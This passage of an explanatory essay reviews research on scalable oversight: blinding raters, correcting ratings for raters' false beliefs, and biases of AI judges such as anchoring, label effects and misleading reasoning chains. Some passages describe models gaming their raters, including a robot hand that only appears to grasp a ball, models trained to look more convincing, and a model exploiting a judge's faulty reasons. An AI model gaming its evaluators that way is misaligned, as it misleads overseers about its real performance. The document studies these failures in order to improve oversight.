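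Wen and colleagues' raters also saw the model's answer, so their results don't show how much persuasiveness would matter if the answer were hidden. Researchers could test this by having raters grade flawed arguments from before and after such training, with and without their conclusions. If cutting the conclusion raised grades more for the trained model's arguments than for the earlier model's, persuasiveness would matter more when the answer is hidden.

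A milder form of blinding shows the rater both conclusions and hides only which one the model prefers. *Confirmation bias* describes the ideal judge of a debate as someone with no prior opinion who doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. This removes the temptation to defer to a model that is usually right. In one of that paper's experiments, people who knew the model's answer became more confident in it after researching the question online, even when it was wrong. A rater who didn't know the model's preference would still have their own opinion of roundabouts, but would be free to compare the best case for each side and notice when an argument fails to support its conclusion.

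### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A developer can also let raters see everything, accept that they will sometimes be mistaken, and correct for the mistakes afterwards. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out the mathematics of one such method. They start with an old experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the raters approved because it looked as if it had grasped the ball.

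The trouble with rating what one can only partly see follows from a simple identity:

$$\text{average rating} = \text{average true value} + O - U$$

Here O is how much raters overrate the robot's behaviour on average, and U is how much they underrate it. Suppose a robot already behaves as well as possible. Further training can't raise its true value, so it can raise the ratings only by increasing O or reducing U. The robot can increase O by looking better than it is, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Reducing U can also do harm, because the robot might spend time holding the ball up to the camera when it could be doing something useful.

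Lang and Forré's remedy is to credit the rating to what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_k \varepsilon_k R_k$$

R is how much the rater values feature k, λ is the extent to which the feature was present, and ε is the extent to which the rater believed it was. A developer who knows ε can work out R from the ratings and then apply R to what really happened. In the example below, the rater sees two videos and cares only about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it knocks over a cup.

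| What happened | What the rater believed | Rating | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand stopped in front of the ball | It grasped the ball | 10 | 0 |
| The hand grasped the ball and knocked over a cup | The same | 4 | 4 |

The rater believed that the hand in the first video had grasped the ball and done nothing else, so grasping must be worth 10. The second rating then implies that knocking over the cup subtracts 6. The hand in the first video did neither, so its corrected value is 0 and the second video is better, whereas ordinary training would favour the first.

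This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. From the second video alone, the developer couldn't tell whether grasping adds 10 and the cup subtracts 6, or grasping adds 5 and the cup subtracts 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the raters' beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

The correction also depends on the developer being right about what the rater believed. Suppose the rater had noticed that the hand missed the ball and gave the hand 10 for moving gently. The developer would wrongly conclude that grasping is worth 10 and train the robot to grasp, which the rater may hardly care about.

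Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list all the concepts a person uses, so they show that a richer list can sometimes replace the exact one. If the developer's list separates holding a ball in the fingers from holding it in the palm, and the rater thinks only of holding it, adding the two gives the rater's concept. But a longer list has more unknown values, and determining them generally takes more varied ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from the concepts that a large AI model represents internally. The proposal is preliminary, and they haven't tested it on human raters.

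The same idea could apply to advice, with grades based on the rater's values and the experts' factual judgments. Suppose the rater who dislikes roundabouts gives answer B a low grade because they expect its recommendation to cause crashes. A developer who knew this could infer that the rater wants fewer crashes, and raise B's grade if the experts expect a roundabout to prevent crashes.

But this method only works if someone knows which features are really present, and often nobody does on the questions for which people propose outcome-blind rating. It would also correct the grade of the recommendation without grading the reasoning, so the answer that recommends a roundabout because the mayor likes them would receive the same correction as B.

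## AI judges and what they are shown

Developers now leave much of the rating to AI judges, language models that score an answer or pick the better of two. These judges can keep up with the amount of text other models write, and they cost very little. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five general-purpose models from 2026 as judges and paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons.

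AI judges also suit experiments on blinding. A person who has graded an argument with its conclusion can't grade it again as if they had never seen the conclusion, so researchers have to compare different people. An AI judge starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can compare its grades for two versions of a text that differ in one item. They can also ask it to guess a hidden conclusion in a separate conversation, where the guess can't affect the grade.

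The comparison has to allow for chance, because a judge may change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from another:

$$\text{effect of a change} = \text{verdicts kept on repetition} - \text{verdicts kept after the change}$$

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. But it also changed about 9% when the prompt was unchanged, so the claim accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

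### When the result or the reasoning sways the verdict

A judge shows "fallacy oversight" if it ignores faulty steps because the final answer is right. Lukassen and colleagues tested for this with 500 mathematics and science questions from an earlier benchmark. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers with the right result, one clearer than the other. It then rewrote the clearer answer so that the reasoning made no sense but the result stayed the same. A judge that had preferred the clearer answer should then have switched to the other one.

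GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, overlooked the broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, while the five models from 2026 overlooked it in 2 to 10. However, the faults were easy to spot. In a problem about the price of a pen, the rewritten solution divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale and then subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge could reject that and still miss an ordinary error such as "3 × 12 = 38". Every answer in the test ended with the correct result, so without a version that removes the result, the experiment can't show that it caused the judges to overlook the faults.

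The reasoning can also influence a judge's verdict on the result. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, reason through and answer 500 factual questions. It got 23% of them right. AI judges then decided whether each answer was right, once with just the question and answer and once with the reasoning as well.

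| Judge | Wrong answers accepted without reasoning | Wrong answers accepted with reasoning | Right answers rejected without reasoning | Right answers rejected with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When shown the reasoning, the weakest judge accepted nearly every answer. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can sometimes use reasoning to find errors, and Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could have raised its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. d′, the measure of ability from the research on belief bias, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude and from about 1.0 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. Claude mainly became stricter. Its drop in d′ could be chance, since only 116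 answers were right, but nothing suggests that the reasoning made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

How smoothly the reasoning read also affected the verdicts. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers before the sentences were added, 18% when they came at the start of the reasoning, and 39% when they came at the end. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so judges that reason first may be harder to sway.

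A developer who only wants to know whether a factual answer is right may therefore do better to hide the reasoning from a weak judge.

### Earlier scores, labels and other opinions

Systems that revise their answers often leave an earlier score in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fell by 22 percentage points.

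The judges could not know that the earlier scores were random, and a real reviewer's low score is some evidence of a fault. But a judge that treated the score as evidence should react more to a 1 than to a 3.9. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1: making it reason through each criterion before scoring, and warning it to ignore earlier scores. They tested both on the summary of one topic and on 219 cases from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. In the second task, the judge chose a category and the earlier verdict was always wrong.

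| Instruction to the judge | Change in the summary's score | Correct categories without the earlier verdict | Correct categories with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 76% | 68% |
| Reason first | −0.63 | 68% | 63% |
| Ignore earlier scores | −0.46 | 74% | 74% |

The warning kept the earlier verdict from influencing the categories but not the score, and having the judge reason first prevented neither effect. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

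Labels can sway a judge too. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. It chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the prompt dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. A date can help show whether a factual answer is out of date, but it should matter less for fiction. GPT-4o still chose the first story 77% of the time when it had the new date and 61% when it had the old one. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge, ever mentioned a label when explaining its choices, so a developer can't find this bias by reading a judge's explanations.

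Some of these cues have little effect on newer judges. When Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to an old, weak model, the five judges from 2026 changed 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. They changed 29 to 38 when one answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

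In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) compare AI judges to the assessors in a clinical trial, who often don't know which treatment a patient received. They had judges rate the same answer with and without seeing six named people's opinions on the question. On a test of common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. GPT-4o and three other judges did the opposite. Applying a single correction to every judge would therefore make some worse.

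### When a judge sees too little

Hiding the source material for an answer from a judge can prevent it from noticing errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, since it was careful and well written. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

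Kumar and colleagues compared "blind" and "informed" judges across seven public datasets. A blind judge saw the answer and, in some datasets, the question. An informed judge also saw the material the answer had to follow, such as a source article or a list of requirements. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three blind judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% (guessing would score 50%). With the documents, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing documents, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

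The figures for finding specific errors are less certain. In 400 answers containing 562 errors that people had marked, the judge found 65% of the errors without the sources and 91% with them. Another AI model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error, and the figures depend on those decisions. When the researchers instead counted any complaint that quoted the faulty text, the judge found 95% without the sources and 92% with them. Without the sources, the judge quoted so much text as faulty that its quotations covered most of the errors, whether or not it had identified them.

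On news summaries, access to the article helped mainly by preventing false accusations:

| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| A correct summary by someone else | 95% | 85% |
| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% |

The reference summary did harm even though it was accurate and relevant. Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as mistakes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, so a judge given both the article and the reference relies on the reference.

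Poor feedback can also make an answer worse. In one test, a model revised 1,080 responses that together had to meet 1,664 requirements, such as length and format. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the model acted on a blind judge's complaints. Those revisions fixed 90 failures and broke 331 requirements that the original responses had met. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, the responses met 87%. With feedback from an informed judge, they met 88%.

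That blind judge wasn't shown the task, which would be unusual in practice. But when the researchers showed it the user's request and hid only the requirements, the model still lost 8 percentage points on a smaller set of responses. The harm was less clear on factual questions. Correct answers fell from 77% to 73% with a blind judge, but they also fell to 74% when the model revised without feedback, so revising may have caused most of the drop.

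One result resembles belief bias. On another set of factual questions, a blind judge wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

### What to show and what to hide

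Kumar and colleagues take a rule from the theory of control systems. A judge sees enough if any two situations that call for different verdicts look different to it:

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

Here w and w′ are two possible sets of facts and requirements, h is the part of them that the judge sees, and a is whether answer y is acceptable. In the building example, the answer "the passages don't contain the answer" is wrong if a passage gives a price and right if none does. A judge that can't see the passages has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

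The same idea helps a developer decide what to hide. Hiding an item does no harm if changing it would never change the grade an answer deserves and the judge has everything else it needs. The date on a short story and the name of the model that wrote an answer can both be hidden on this basis. A source article can't, because changing it could change the grade the answer deserves. An earlier score can be hidden if the judge can check the answer for itself, but a judge that can't may need the score as evidence, just as a rater who doesn't know a surgeon's reasons may learn something from the result.

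Answer B in the roundabout example includes the claim that the worst crashes at this crossroads are side-on collisions. To check that claim, a judge needs the accident records from before the decision but not B's recommendation to build a roundabout. The judge needs the recommendation only when checking whether the argument supports it. With AI judges, a developer can easily separate these two jobs. One conversation would check the claims against the records with the recommendation hidden, and another would check whether the claims support the recommendation.

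Whether to show a judge the answer key depends on the question. On questions with one right answer, Kumar and colleagues' judge scored 64.5% with neither the key nor the supporting facts, 85.2% with the facts and 91.9% with the key alone. In Guerra and colleagues' test, a key also widened the gap between judges' average ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.6 to 3.3 points on a five-point scale. But the right answers were the key itself, so the judges only had to compare two texts and didn't need to check any reasoning.

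None of these experiments removed an argument's conclusion and kept the rest. In the proposed experiment with 40 disputed questions, an AI judge could grade each of the 160 arguments ten times in every version except the one that reveals the recommendation later. Those 6,400 grades would cost less than $50 at the highest price that Lukassen and colleagues paid. The result would apply to AI judges, though, and people might react differently.

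### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason, and a test that counts only correct verdicts won't reveal it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called Rationale Consistency to catch such cases. GPT-5 first splits people's written explanations of their comparisons into separate points. A judge then lists its five main reasons, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason only once. The score is the average share of human points that the judge also found.

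In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 model chose B and matched three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it cited the emoji and clear labels as strengths and matched none of the expert's points. Across the test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the points humans made.

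Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. These results contain no evidence that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone.

They then trained a judge on reasons as well as verdicts. A wrong verdict earned nothing. A right verdict earned more if the judge's reasons matched the human ones, especially if the matching reasons came first:

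$$\text{reward} = \text{verdict} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

The verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and H is the number of human points. For the judge's k-th reason, m is 1 if the reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the first k reasons that match. If the verdict is right, there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth reasons match, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16.

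This judge chose correctly 87.1% of the time on one standard test and 82.0% on another, 3 and 7 percentage points better than a judge trained on verdicts alone. Rationale Consistency rose from 25% to 37%, reversing the decline seen in verdict-only training.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the problem more directly. Their "spurious correctness" is the share of a judge's right verdicts whose reasons miss the main point of a reference explanation. They trained a model called Qwen3-14B in two ways and tested it on the same collection of human comparisons that Wang and colleagues had used:

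| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training the judge only on verdicts made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. In a smaller model, the reasons stayed about the same.

Lai and colleagues also used two existing judges to train a third model. The judges were almost equally accurate, but the first gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. The trained model's reward rose with both judges, but its performance on other tests collapsed with the first and improved with the second. This fits the idea that a model learns to exploit a judge's bad reasoning, but two judges can differ in many other ways.

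The reference explanations are a weakness of *R-Align*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. For two of the three test collections, it had no human reasons to work from. The researchers told it which answer had won and had it explain why. An explanation written by someone who knows the result may make the winner's strengths look more decisive than they were, so the reference explanations may be biased by hindsight.

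Human reasons are a better but imperfect standard. In Wu's experiment, people confidently explained choices they hadn't made, so raters' written reasons may not be why they chose as they did. A judge also gets no credit for finding a real fault that every human missed. And since the judges in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned the labels that swayed them, training on reasons may partly teach a judge to write more human-sounding explanations. A stronger test is to change one item in the prompt and check whether the verdict changes.

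### Arguments with no answer key

Expert opinion is the only standard for grading the philosophical critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected. Researchers train a judge to predict the experts' grades and test it on grades it hasn't seen. If the experts favour conclusions they agree with, the test can't reveal this bias. Suppose they add 0.1 to the grade of every critique they agree with. A judge that learns to do the same will match their grades better than an unbiased judge, so it will look more accurate.

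The experts agreed closely on one critique despite being divided over its conclusion, but one case can't show that belief had no effect on ratings of the other 950. Hiding the conclusions would be difficult because a judge needs to know which position a critique attacks, just as it needs the article to check a summary.

Researchers could instead record what each expert believes before grading starts. If supporters and opponents of a position grade the same critiques differently, the researchers could train one AI judge on each group's grades and compare the two judges on new critiques. If the gap between the judges' grades depends on what a critique concludes, that would suggest that the experts' beliefs had become part of the grading standard.

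Training the judge on reasons could also help here. In the Bertie and Madeline example, a judge that has to name the premise with the hidden "ought" can't earn full marks just by agreeing with the verdict. But the experts would have to write those reasons, and people search harder for faults in arguments they dislike.
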